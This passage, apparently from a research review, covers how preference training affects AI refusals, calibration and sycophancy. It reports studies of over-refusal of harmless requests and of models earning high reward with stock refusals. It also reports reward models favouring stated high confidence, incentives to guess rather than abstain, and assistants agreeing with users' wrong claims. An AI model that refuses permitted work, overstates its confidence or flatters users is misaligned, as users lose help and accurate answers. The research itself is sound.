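Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected judgements about helpfulness and harm separately. In one task, raters asked a model for help and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In the other, known as red teaming, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The chosen reply became part of the conversation, so conversations tended to improve in the first task and get worse in the second.

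The core dataset had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 from red teaming. The researchers mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped to draw on the wisdom of crowds, but at one stage roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data.

Bai and colleagues measured the conflict between the two sets by training reward models on mixtures ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness, each containing 42,000 comparisons. A reward model trained on one set alone did significantly worse than chance on the other, so the two sets of judgements must often conflict. If somebody asks for help planning a bank robbery, for example, the clearer plan is both the more helpful reply and the more harmful one.

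Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons could do well on both tasks, and larger models did better. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that the reward model in effect classifies the request and then applies the matching standard. Larger models may be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones.

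Language models trained with both sets of ratings were much less harmful than models trained only for helpfulness. *Constitutional AI* (2022) repeats this result in its account of the earlier work. Both kinds of model came from the same general process, so the added red-teaming judgements are the most likely cause of the difference. This is more direct evidence that ratings shape refusals than any comparison between a base model and a finished product.

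Earlier in the project, however, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. Some recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to harmlessness being an easier goal than helpfulness. On a red-teaming prompt, the model probably only had to recognise that the request was harmful and reply with something like "I can't answer that" to get a very high score, whereas a high helpfulness score required knowledge and skill. Harmlessness scores therefore rose faster during training, and by the end they were near the top of the range in the rating data while helpfulness scores were still ordinary.

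The red-teaming instructions made this worse. Raters picked the more harmful reply, so the reward model learned what to avoid but little about what an excellent reply would look like. Bai and colleagues wanted the model to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it, which they compare to hostage negotiation. But each conversation continued from the more harmful reply, so the later turns contained few examples of a model handling the situation well. The researchers recommended that future projects have raters choose the best reply instead.

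They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. This changed how often the model was trained on each kind of request without changing the ratings. The amount of refusal in a finished model therefore depends partly on choices the developer makes after the rating is over. Another such choice was how strongly to optimise. The researchers set the penalty weight at 0.001 (β = 1,000 in the notation used here), so the penalty did little to restrain the model.

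The reward model could score an admission of ignorance badly on an ordinary question, even though it scored refusals of dangerous requests well. In one test, the researchers wrote two replies to a request to explain US presidential elections. One said it didn't know and suggested a Google search. The other was detailed and fluent but gave the wrong number of electors, and the reward model strongly preferred it. The researchers' writing may have been unlike the model-written text in the training data, which would make it harder to score. But they also report that raters often preferred replies with broken web links, although checking a link takes seconds.

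### How refusals spread to harmless requests

To score refusals high on some prompts and low on others, a reward model has to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Over-refusal can start when the training data do not show where the boundary between them lies.

Suppose every comparison about killing or weapons concerns a harmful request, and raters choose a refusal over a dangerous answer 90% of the time. At least two rules fit these data equally well. The reward model could learn to favour refusals when an answer would help somebody cause harm, or it could learn to favour "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" whenever the prompt contains an alarming word. The two rules would give different results on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How do I kill a program that has frozen my laptop?", but the data contain no prompts of this kind.

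A 90:10 preference gives refusals a reward lead of 2.2. If a quarter of that lead carries over to the question about the laptop, and the starting model refuses such questions 2% of the time, ideal training at β = 10 raises the refusal rate to 83%. The raters judged every case correctly and none wanted a refusal on the laptop question, so the error comes from the selection of prompts they saw.

A developer can correct over-refusal by adding comparisons in which the refusal is rejected. The data then includes harmful requests where a refusal is preferred to a dangerous answer, and harmless requests in similar words where an answer is preferred to a refusal. If the two kinds are equally common, neither the wording of a refusal nor the word "kill" in a request predicts which response is preferred, so the reward model can fit the data only by using what the person is asking for.

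Developers can also apply this balance before preference training. NVIDIA's report on its open model, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), describes safety examples for supervised fine-tuning that combine harmful prompts and known jailbreak techniques with safe prompts. To produce good refusals, NVIDIA added safety instructions to the harmful prompts, then removed unsuitable responses with an automatic safety classifier. The refusals vary with the subject. For prompts about self-harm, for example, the instructions encourage the model to mention a suicide prevention helpline. This variety should make it harder for a model to learn one stock apology, but the report does not compare models trained with and without it.

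Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) did make such a comparison in *FalseReject*. They built a set of 16,000 requests that look dangerous but have a safe reading. One language model wrote the requests and tried to make them look worse, while another judged whether they were really unsafe. The researchers kept a request only if at least one of several test models refused it. They also generated answers that distinguish the safe reading from the unsafe one, help with the safe one and explain the concern about the unsafe one.

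They then trained base models on 12,000 general examples, with or without about 1,300 examples from the new collection. The table gives results for two of the models. A partial answer counts as a success on a harmless prompt if it is useful, and on a harmful prompt if it is safe.

| Test | Llama 3 8B: without → with | Qwen 2.5 7B: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts from FalseReject answered | 57.4% → 98.8% | 65.5% → 99.2% |
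| Harmless prompts from OR-Bench-Hard answered | 44.6% → 64.7% | 53.3% → 77.5% |
| Harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench handled safely | 94.7% → 95.6% | 91.8% → 94.7% |

The models improved on FalseReject partly because its test prompts came from the same process as the training examples. On OR-Bench-Hard, a fairer test because another team made it, they still refused many harmless requests, but considerably fewer than before, with no loss of safety.

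Another part of the experiment shows why an over-refusal rate needs to be read alongside a safety rate. When the general examples were worked reasoning problems, Llama 3 8B answered 97.3% of the harmless FalseReject prompts without training on the new examples. But it handled only 32.9% of the harmful SORRY-Bench prompts safely, so it was answering almost everything. Adding the new examples raised the FalseReject figure to 100% and the SORRY-Bench figure to 97.8%.

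Zhang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, so no rater compared any responses. Their experiment supports the idea that models need examples of both requests they should answer and requests they should refuse. It does not measure how much over-refusal in commercial models comes from one-sided preference data.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Even with balanced data, developers still face a problem if the model can only answer in full or refuse. Some requests have both legitimate and dangerous uses, and the wording may not reveal which one the person intends.

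*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two prompts that asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. o3 fully answered the first, which read like an engineering exercise, but refused the second, which was blunter. The information would have been equally dangerous in both cases. The model had learned to judge the apparent intention behind a request, so a change of tone was enough to get the answer.

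OpenAI's alternative, safe completion, scores the harm in the answer. During reinforcement learning, each response gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both from 0 to 1, and

reward = helpfulness × safety

A severe breach of OpenAI's written policy has a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however useful it is. A curt refusal might score 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A response that withholds the dangerous details but gives general safety advice and suggests consulting a licensed professional might score 1 and 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. With this formula, a model can no longer get close to the maximum reward by giving stock refusals, as Bai and colleagues' early models did.

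The supervised stage changed too. Models had previously learned to choose between complying and refusing. Under the new method, they could also learn from examples of giving only general guidance, or of declining and offering an alternative.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept the architecture, the text used for the base model, the amount of safety training and the rest of the post-training data the same. The only difference was that one version's safety training used the older refusal method and the other's used safe completion.

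Human reviewers then compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, drawn from real ChatGPT use. Three to five people judged each pair of responses, shown in random order with the models' names hidden. They did not see OpenAI's safety policy and relied on their own sense of what was dangerous.

| Measure | Refusal training | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (share of responses rated safe or borderline safe) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
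| Helpfulness (share of comparisons won) | 0.30 | 0.53 |

The remaining 17% of helpfulness comparisons were ties. The difference in safety was small, and Yuan and colleagues describe the two versions as matched on safety, but the share of responses that reviewers called clearly unsafe fell by a third. Reviewers also tended to prefer safe completion when they weighed safety and helpfulness together.

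AI graders found a similar pattern on about 9,000 prompts. The largest gain in helpfulness, more than one point on a four-point scale, came on malicious prompts. Part of that gain comes from how the scale works, since it gives a flat refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with safety advice a higher one. The human reviewers, who did not use this scale, also found the new responses more helpful. The AI graders found the new responses slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, although the remaining failures tended to be less severe.

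This is strong evidence that the method of safety training changes how a model refuses, since so much else was equal. The experiment cannot show whether the new example answers or the new reward mattered more, because Yuan and colleagues changed both. They also did not vary the raters. A developer can evidently reduce unhelpful refusals by changing what the score measures and how its parts combine, without collecting better human judgements.

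### Refusals in current models

Researchers usually measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that sound dangerous. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, used 962 prompts from OR-Bench and 214 from an older test called XSTest. A judge model classified each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the over-refusal rate was the share of responses classified as either kind of refusal.

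Measured refusal rates depend heavily on the difficulty of the prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested the same models on several prompt collections and found average refusal rates of 6.2% on OR-Bench, 12.1% on XSTest and 40.5% on their own test set, for which they had selected prompts that models refuse. On that set, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied fully with fewer than half of the requests, while DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.5%. None of these figures measures how often an ordinary user meets a needless refusal.

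*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the older tests were close to saturated, with the tested models making too few errors for the scores to separate them well. On the harder prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, Anthropic's Opus 5 still failed to answer 23.6% of requests, but the model itself refused only 6.2%. A separate classifier, which screens requests before they reach the model, blocked the other 17.4%. Almost three quarters of the apparent over-refusal therefore came from a filter outside the model, and retraining the model on different ratings would not remove it.

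Refusal rates also vary widely by subject. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 97.2% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 80.6%, compared with 0.6% for Mistral Large 3. Opus 4.7 refused in 91.7% of trials with benign prompts, although there were only 12 such prompts, each tried five times. Framing also affected some models' refusal rates. Amazon Nova Pro refused in 0.6% of trials with the standard framing and in 86.7% with one alternative framing.

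*HealMed* (2026) found almost the opposite pattern on medical questions. It put open-ended questions to four models in nine languages and found an explicit refusal rate of 0.06% for GPT-5.4 and zero for Gemini 3 Flash. The study counted only responses that declined outright and gave no useful information, so these figures exclude evasive answers. Still, the contrast with biology suggests that developers set boundaries separately for each subject. The two results don't suggest that raters have taught current models a general reluctance to discuss sensitive matters.

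Measured refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. Many studies search responses for phrases such as "I cannot". In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while a judge that read the whole response found 20.9%, because the model often opens with an apology and then answers. The phrase search undercounted refusals by Opus 5, giving 7.0% against the judge's 11.5%, because that model refuses in a conversational tone. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a standard safety classifier misses over-refusal, because it correctly labels a refusal of a harmless request as safe.

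How refusals are measured matters most when researchers compare a model before and after training. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* notes that base models do not reliably use the stock phrases that researchers search for to detect refusals. If training only teaches a model to phrase its refusals in the usual way, the measured refusal rate rises even though the model withholds no more than before.

Comparisons between released products are also hard to interpret because many things change at once. Human reviewers rated GPT-5's reasoning model safer than o3 (0.90 against 0.85) and found it more helpful in 56% of comparisons, against 32% for o3. These results point in the same direction as the controlled experiment, but Yuan and colleagues note that the two products differ in architecture, training data and general ability. A developer may also have added or adjusted an input filter between releases.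 Any of these changes could reduce refusals from one version to the next, even if the raters and their judgements stayed the same.

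## Training experiments on confidence and uncertainty

A model may also need to decline a question because it doesn't know the answer. Ideally, training would make it abstain, or at least hedge, on the questions it would probably get wrong. To test whether it does, researchers need to measure the model's confidence and compare it with its accuracy.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

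ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about dates. It is 90% confident in 60 of its answers, of which 45 (75%) are right. It is 60% confident in the other 40, of which 24 (60%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

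A low ECE does not guarantee that the confidence is useful. This model gets 69 answers right, so it could reach an ECE of zero by reporting 69% confidence in every answer, but its confidence would then give no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Many studies therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Reporting 69% every time gives an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level, while the model's original confidence scores give 0.58.

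Both measures depend on what counts as confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, separate three signals:

- the probability that the model internally assigns to the words of its answer
- the confidence that it states when asked, such as "80% sure"
- its behaviour, such as hedging or abstaining

A model's internal probabilities, stated confidence and wording can differ. A model might give the words "The lighthouse opened in 1861" a probability of 40%, state 90% confidence when asked, and otherwise include no hedge. Most users see only the text, so they rely on the stated confidence and the wording. An experiment on internal probabilities may therefore reveal little about what users read.

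### Early results on RLHF and calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the best-known evidence that post-training can harm calibration. On a multiple-choice test, the probabilities the base model assigned to its answers matched its accuracy fairly well. Calibration error rose after post-training, which included RLHF. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it does not show whether the raters, the example answers or the optimisation caused the change.

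Developers have since published little of this kind. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They describe their check as an illustration rather than a complete survey.

Finished models can still differ widely in calibration. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on medical exam questions. When GPT-4 gave its chosen options an average probability of 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at similar confidence.

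In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found that the confidence an RLHF model states in words can be better calibrated than its internal probabilities. RLHF can therefore distort a model's internal probabilities more than its stated confidence.

Even the distorted probabilities may retain useful information. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, cites a 2022 finding by Kadavath and colleagues that RLHF models looked poorly calibrated until the researchers adjusted a single setting, the temperature. Raising the temperature divides the log-odds between every pair of possible answers by the same number. If training had tripled all these log-odds, turning a 60:40 split into 77:23, a temperature of 3 would restore the original probabilities. The success of such a simple adjustment suggests that RLHF had inflated the models' confidence but largely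 preserved how they ranked their answers.

### Reward models that favour high stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, investigated whether reward models cause language models to state high confidence. They first compared two models, one trained through RLHF with a reward model and the other through direct preference optimisation, with their versions from before preference training. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The earlier versions gave a range of ratings, while the later ones mostly gave ratings near 10.

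The researchers then tested reward models on RewardBench, a collection of chosen and rejected responses. They added a confidence rating to the end of each response and had the reward models score two versions of it, one with a random rating from 7 to 10 and one with a rating from 0 to 3. All the reward models favoured the high-confidence versions, to varying degrees, even when the response was a rejected one. The quality of the response cannot explain this preference, since only the rating differed. The bias was weaker when the prompt did not explain the confidence scale.

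Raters may not have taught the reward models this preference directly. Leng and colleagues note that preference data generally contain no confidence ratings, so few raters can have judged one. The reward models may have generalised from raters marking down hedged answers, or their underlying language models may already have associated high confidence ratings with good answers.

One of the two remedies Leng and colleagues tried was to correct the reward model with further training. They took comparisons with a clear winner, about 2,500 from each of twelve datasets, and gave every response both a high and a low confidence rating. They then trained the reward model to score chosen responses higher when the confidence rating was high, and rejected responses higher when it was low. This required no fact-checking, but it depends on the original choices being right. If raters had chosen "1861" in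 the lighthouse example, the corrected model would reward high confidence in that answer.

The other remedy keeps the reward model and changes the calculation. The reward model scores the response without its confidence rating, and the training program adjusts the result:

adjusted reward = reward + 2 × (reward − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Confidence ranges from 0 to 1, and the running average covers recent rewards. If a response scores one point above the average, a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 points. If it scores one point below, a confidence of 0.9 subtracts 0.8 points, while a confidence of 0.2 adds 0.6.

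The table gives the ECE of stated confidence for Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning first. For the last three columns, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence rating. Ordinary RLHF used the same prompts without that request.

| Test | Before RLHF | Ordinary RLHF | Rating requested, ordinary reward | Rating requested, corrected reward model | Rating requested, adjusted reward |
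|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| Science exams (SciQ) | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Counting objects | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |

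Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF worsened calibration, but this model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell on four of the six tests. Changes in accuracy explain the apparent conflict. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so its average confidence is the sum of its ECE and accuracy. By this calculation, ordinary RLHF raised stated confidence on all six tests, but by less than two percentage points. The ECE fell on four tests because accuracy rose by more than confidence did.

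The effect was much larger when training included requests for a confidence rating and the ordinary reward model scored the result. By the same calculation, the model's average stated confidence was 99 to 100% on every test, even though it was right only 10% of the time on school mathematics. RLHF had apparently taught it to give the highest rating almost regardless of the question.

The most informative comparison is between that version and the one with the corrected reward model, because only the reward model differed. The correction reduced the ECE on all six tests for both Llama 3 8B and a second model, Mistral 7B. On CommonsenseQA, Llama's average stated confidence fell from nearly 100% to about 89%, with almost no change in accuracy. The correction did not reduce general quality. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following, Llama scored 8.00 after ordinary RLHF, 8.05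 with the corrected reward model and 7.87 with the adjusted reward.

These remedies lowered the model's stated confidence overall but did little to make it a better guide to which answers were right. With the corrected reward model, Llama's AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.61 across the tests. The adjusted reward reduced the ECE on TruthfulQA, but the AUROC fell to 0.49, slightly worse than chance.

A version of the correction for direct preference optimisation did better on this point. It raised Mistral's AUROC on the science questions from 0.58 to 0.72, although ECE rose slightly. On TruthfulQA, ECE fell from 0.291 to 0.104 and AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.62.

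### Causes of overconfidence that don't involve raters

As with preference collapse, training for a high reward can create overconfidence even when the reward is accurate. Suppose that, given everything a model knows, one of two dates has a 60% chance of being right. If the model learns by imitating correct answers, as in supervised fine-tuning, it scores best by giving that date a probability of 60%. Its average score, the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right date, is then −0.67, compared with −1.85 if it gives the more likely date 99%. If reinforcement learning instead gives the model one point for each correct answer, it scores best by picking the more likely date every time.

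*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested this difference by training the same 4-billion-parameter model with three methods on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning gave an ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by improving accuracy, but it did not fix the underlying calibration. Its AUROC was 0.809. Direct preference optimisation showed a similar pattern. The model had gone through reinforcement learning before the experiment, so supervised fine-tuning repaired calibration that earlier training had damaged.

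*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) identifies another cause. Most tests of language models score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. If a model has a 20% chance of guessing the lighthouse's opening year, guessing scores 0.2 points on average, while saying "I don't know" scores zero. A verifiable reward that accepts only the exact year creates the same incentive to guess during training.

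According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026), four widely used tests have this property. On four-option questions, for example, a random guess earns 0.25 points on average. Ravikumar distinguishes two ways such a test can affect models. If developers use its questions for reinforcement learning, the training changes the model directly. If they use the test only for evaluation, the scores influence which models they choose to release. Neither effect requires raters to prefer confident answers, although people designed the scoring in both cases.

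*AbstentionBench* (2025), by Kirichenko and colleagues, tests models on 20 datasets that include questions they should decline to answer. Ravikumar reports that training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, including in subjects that the training had covered. Such training typically rewards correct final answers, so raters probably did not cause the decline. But the average covers only two pairs of models, and the test mainly concerns questions that nobody could answer from the information provided, unlike the lighthouse question, which is obscure but answerable.

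Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, examined training without raters under more controlled conditions. They started from one instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters and trained three versions of it on the same collection of mathematics problems:

- Supervised fine-tuning imitated correct solutions written by a larger model.
- Reinforcement learning used a verifiable reward for the final answer.
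- Distillation had the model write its own solutions and used a larger model's probabilities to correct them word by word.

The "three stages" of their analysis are before, during and after the model's reasoning. The training methods were alternatives, not successive steps.

Ideally, a model's internal confidence before it starts to reason should be higher on problems it will solve. The original model had an average AUROC of 0.59 on this test. Distillation raised the figure to 0.64, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 0.53 and reinforcement learning to 0.32. A figure below 0.5 means the reinforcement-learning version tended to be more confident on the problems it failed.

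The ranking changed after the reasoning. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and took a vote among the final answers. Keeping only the most confident tenth of the solutions raised the reinforcement-learning version's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4% after supervised fine-tuning and from 58.5% to 53.5% after distillation.

Training with an automatic check can therefore make a model's confidence misleading at one point and useful at another. These tests measure how well confidence separates successes from failures in mathematics, so they do not show whether the model was overconfident on average. The experiment also cannot compare the effects of raters and automatic checks, because it included no version trained on human preferences.

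### Rewarding "I don't know"

If scoring encourages guessing, changing the scoring should encourage abstention. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a threshold t in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns t. If the model's probability of being right is p, answering earns p points on average, so the model should answer only when p is greater than t. In a case study published in 2026, they found that four frontier models abstained more as t rose. But when t was 0.75 or 0.9, all four scored worse than a model that abstained on every question.

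Moon tested whether smaller open models follow such a rule, using 12 versions from four training recipes. With t at 0.75, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9, which should have increased abstention, reduced it by 0.8 percentage points. The models responded to the wording of the prompt and barely to the penalty for a mistake. A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model can identify when it is likely to be wrong.

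Simply telling a model to admit uncertainty can also lose many correct answers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, studied wrong answers whose tokens models gave an average internal probability of at least 95%. They told Llama 3 8B to reply "I do not know" unless it was completely confident. This removed only 5.6% of these confident errors, but the model kept just 65.2% of the answers it had previously given confidently and correctly.

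Several researchers have tried to train models to abstain. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to apply stated confidence thresholds, but the model did not consistently follow thresholds it had not seen in training. When Moon trained it on four thresholds instead of two, it answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but it still failed a test Moon had specified in advance.

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, had more success with questions that have no answer, such as a problem that asks for x² + y without defining y. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a mixture in which about 30% of the questions were unanswerable. Apart from one point for following the format, the rewards were as follows:

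| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", with a correct explanation of what is missing | −1 | 1 |

The model became better at abstaining on unanswerable questions and explaining why, while largely keeping its performance on answerable ones. Liang and colleagues describe it as competitive with much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1, on the unanswerable questions.

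However, this reward would not encourage the model to be honest about the lighthouse. That question has an answer, so a wrong year would earn 0 and "I don't know" would lose a point. On such questions, the reward encourages guessing even more strongly than the scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise. The model learns to recognise faulty questions, which is a different skill from recognising gaps in its own knowledge.

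Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, did penalise mistakes on answerable questions. With a threshold of τ, a correct answer scored 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and an abstention 0. At a threshold of 0.85, for example, a correct answer scored 0.15 and a wrong one −0.85. They trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, with four variants of reinforcement learning, three times each with different random seeds. They compared the variants on thresholds not used in training and found no consistent gain from the changes they tested.

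A separate answer selector worked better than a simpler filter based on the original model's own estimate of whether its answer was true. With the selector, the original model wrote an answer, another trained component estimated the probability that it was correct, and the system gave the answer only if the estimate exceeded the threshold. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the selector answered 30.9% of questions and got 14.5% of those wrong, whereas the filter answered 20.2% and got 23.0% of those wrong. On a second dataset, NQ-Open, the selector beat the filter but still scored below a system that always abstained.

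The reinforcement-learning result is inconclusive. Each run used only 504 questions and 252 model updates, so longer training might have worked. The selector also learned from more questions, so the experiment does not show that selection is better in general, but it does show that a reward with the right incentive is not enough to teach good judgement about when to answer.

### How much of the overconfidence comes from raters

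Huang and colleagues tracked confident errors through the training of Tülu 3 8B, whose developers published a version after every stage. Each version answered 22,267 factual questions. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Version | Confident and wrong | Confident and right | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.28% | 6.49% | 4% |
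| After supervised fine-tuning | 1.16% | 13.25% | 8% |
| After direct preference optimisation | 2.79% | 21.29% | 12% |
| After training with verifiable rewards | 3.83% | 24.62% | 13% |

A well-calibrated model is wrong on at most about 5% of the answers it gives with at least 95% confidence. The base model met that standard, but each stage of training moved the model further from it, and the rate of confident errors rose by 3.55 percentage points in total. Preference training accounts for 46% of this rise, training with verifiable rewards for 29% and supervised fine-tuning for 25%. These shares might differ if the stages came in another order, because each stage built on the previous one.

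Other comparisons have found poorer calibration after preference training. Moon measured overconfidence on multiple-choice questions as the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy. Across the four recipes, overconfidence was 9.3 percentage points higher after the preference stage than after supervised fine-tuning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found that the one trained with direct preference optimisation was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised versions were better calibrated.

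The effects of preference training may not all come from human raters. Huang and colleagues also studied Zephyr, a version of Mistral 7B whose preference stage used comparisons made by AI, from the UltraFeedback dataset, instead of human ones. Confident errors rose from 0.84% in the base model to 2.99% after that stage. The AI judges may have acquired a bias toward confident answers from people, but the increase could also come from the training objective.

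Training for longer on the same preference data can increase a model's confident errors. Huang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 3,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. The model made 1,630 confident errors on the test questions after one pass through the data and 2,409 after eight. They then limited how far training could widen the gap between the preferred and the rejected response. With this limit, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes, 35% fewer than without it, and its accuracy was higher. The limit made little difference after a single pass.

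The chat format also contributes to confident errors. Huang and colleagues tested three finished models with and without the markers that divide a chat into turns. Removing the markers reduced confident errors by 47% for Mistral 7B, 83% for Llama 3 8B and 59% for Qwen3 8B. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the models' weights are the main cause, because even without the markers all three made more confident errors than their base models. But by their own counts, the chat format accounts for more than half of the increase in Llama and Qwen. The exact proportions are uncertain, since the base models received two worked examples that the finished models did not. The counts also vary within the paper, which reports 924 confident errors for Qwen3 8B in this comparison and 1,768 in the main results.

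Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite another 2026 experiment on format, in which Sanz-Guerrero and other colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were significantly more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own output than when the user supplied it. The answer is equally likely to be right in both cases, so at least one of the confidence levels must be wrong. Raters could have contributed to this difference, but so could supervised fine-tuning, which also trains a model to produce the assistant's side of a conversation.

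Human raters are at most a partial cause of overconfidence in a model's internal probabilities. In Tülu 3, the entire preference stage accounts for less than half of the rise in confident errors, and some of that probably comes from the optimisation itself. The evidence that reward models contribute is stronger for stated confidence, because Leng and colleagues changed only the reward model and the model then claimed less confidence. But they had not traced the bias they corrected to raters. None of these experiments compared otherwise identical models trained on judgements from careful and careless raters, which is necessary to measure how much the raters contribute.

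## Training experiments on sycophancy and convincing errors

A model can win more approval because more of its answers are right, or because its wrong answers have become more convincing. Both affect the approval rate:

approval = accuracy × (share of right answers approved) + (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers approved)

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and people approve 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Overall approval is then 60%. If training raises accuracy to 75%, overall approval rises to 70%. But it also rises to 70% if accuracy stays at 50% and people start approving 60% of the wrong answers. A developer who tracks only approval or win rates can't tell these outcomes apart, so an experiment has to measure accuracy and the approval of wrong answers separately.

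### Do raters prefer agreement?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time when a user questioned its correct answers. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the researchers investigated whether that feedback contributed to the sycophancy.

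"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analysed 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, using GPT-4 to judge how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A regression on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. No single feature changed a response's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favoured truthful responses.

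A six-point effect is small in the data, but under ideal training at β = 10, a 56:44 preference multiplies the odds of the favoured response by about 11.

The analysis did not consider whether the user was right, but agreeing with a correct user is not sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, repeated the test with a language model that first judged whether the user's claim was valid and then scored how far each response endorsed it. The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable response minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points. The study uses LMArena's older name, Chatbot Arena.

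| User's claim | HH-RLHF | LMArena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

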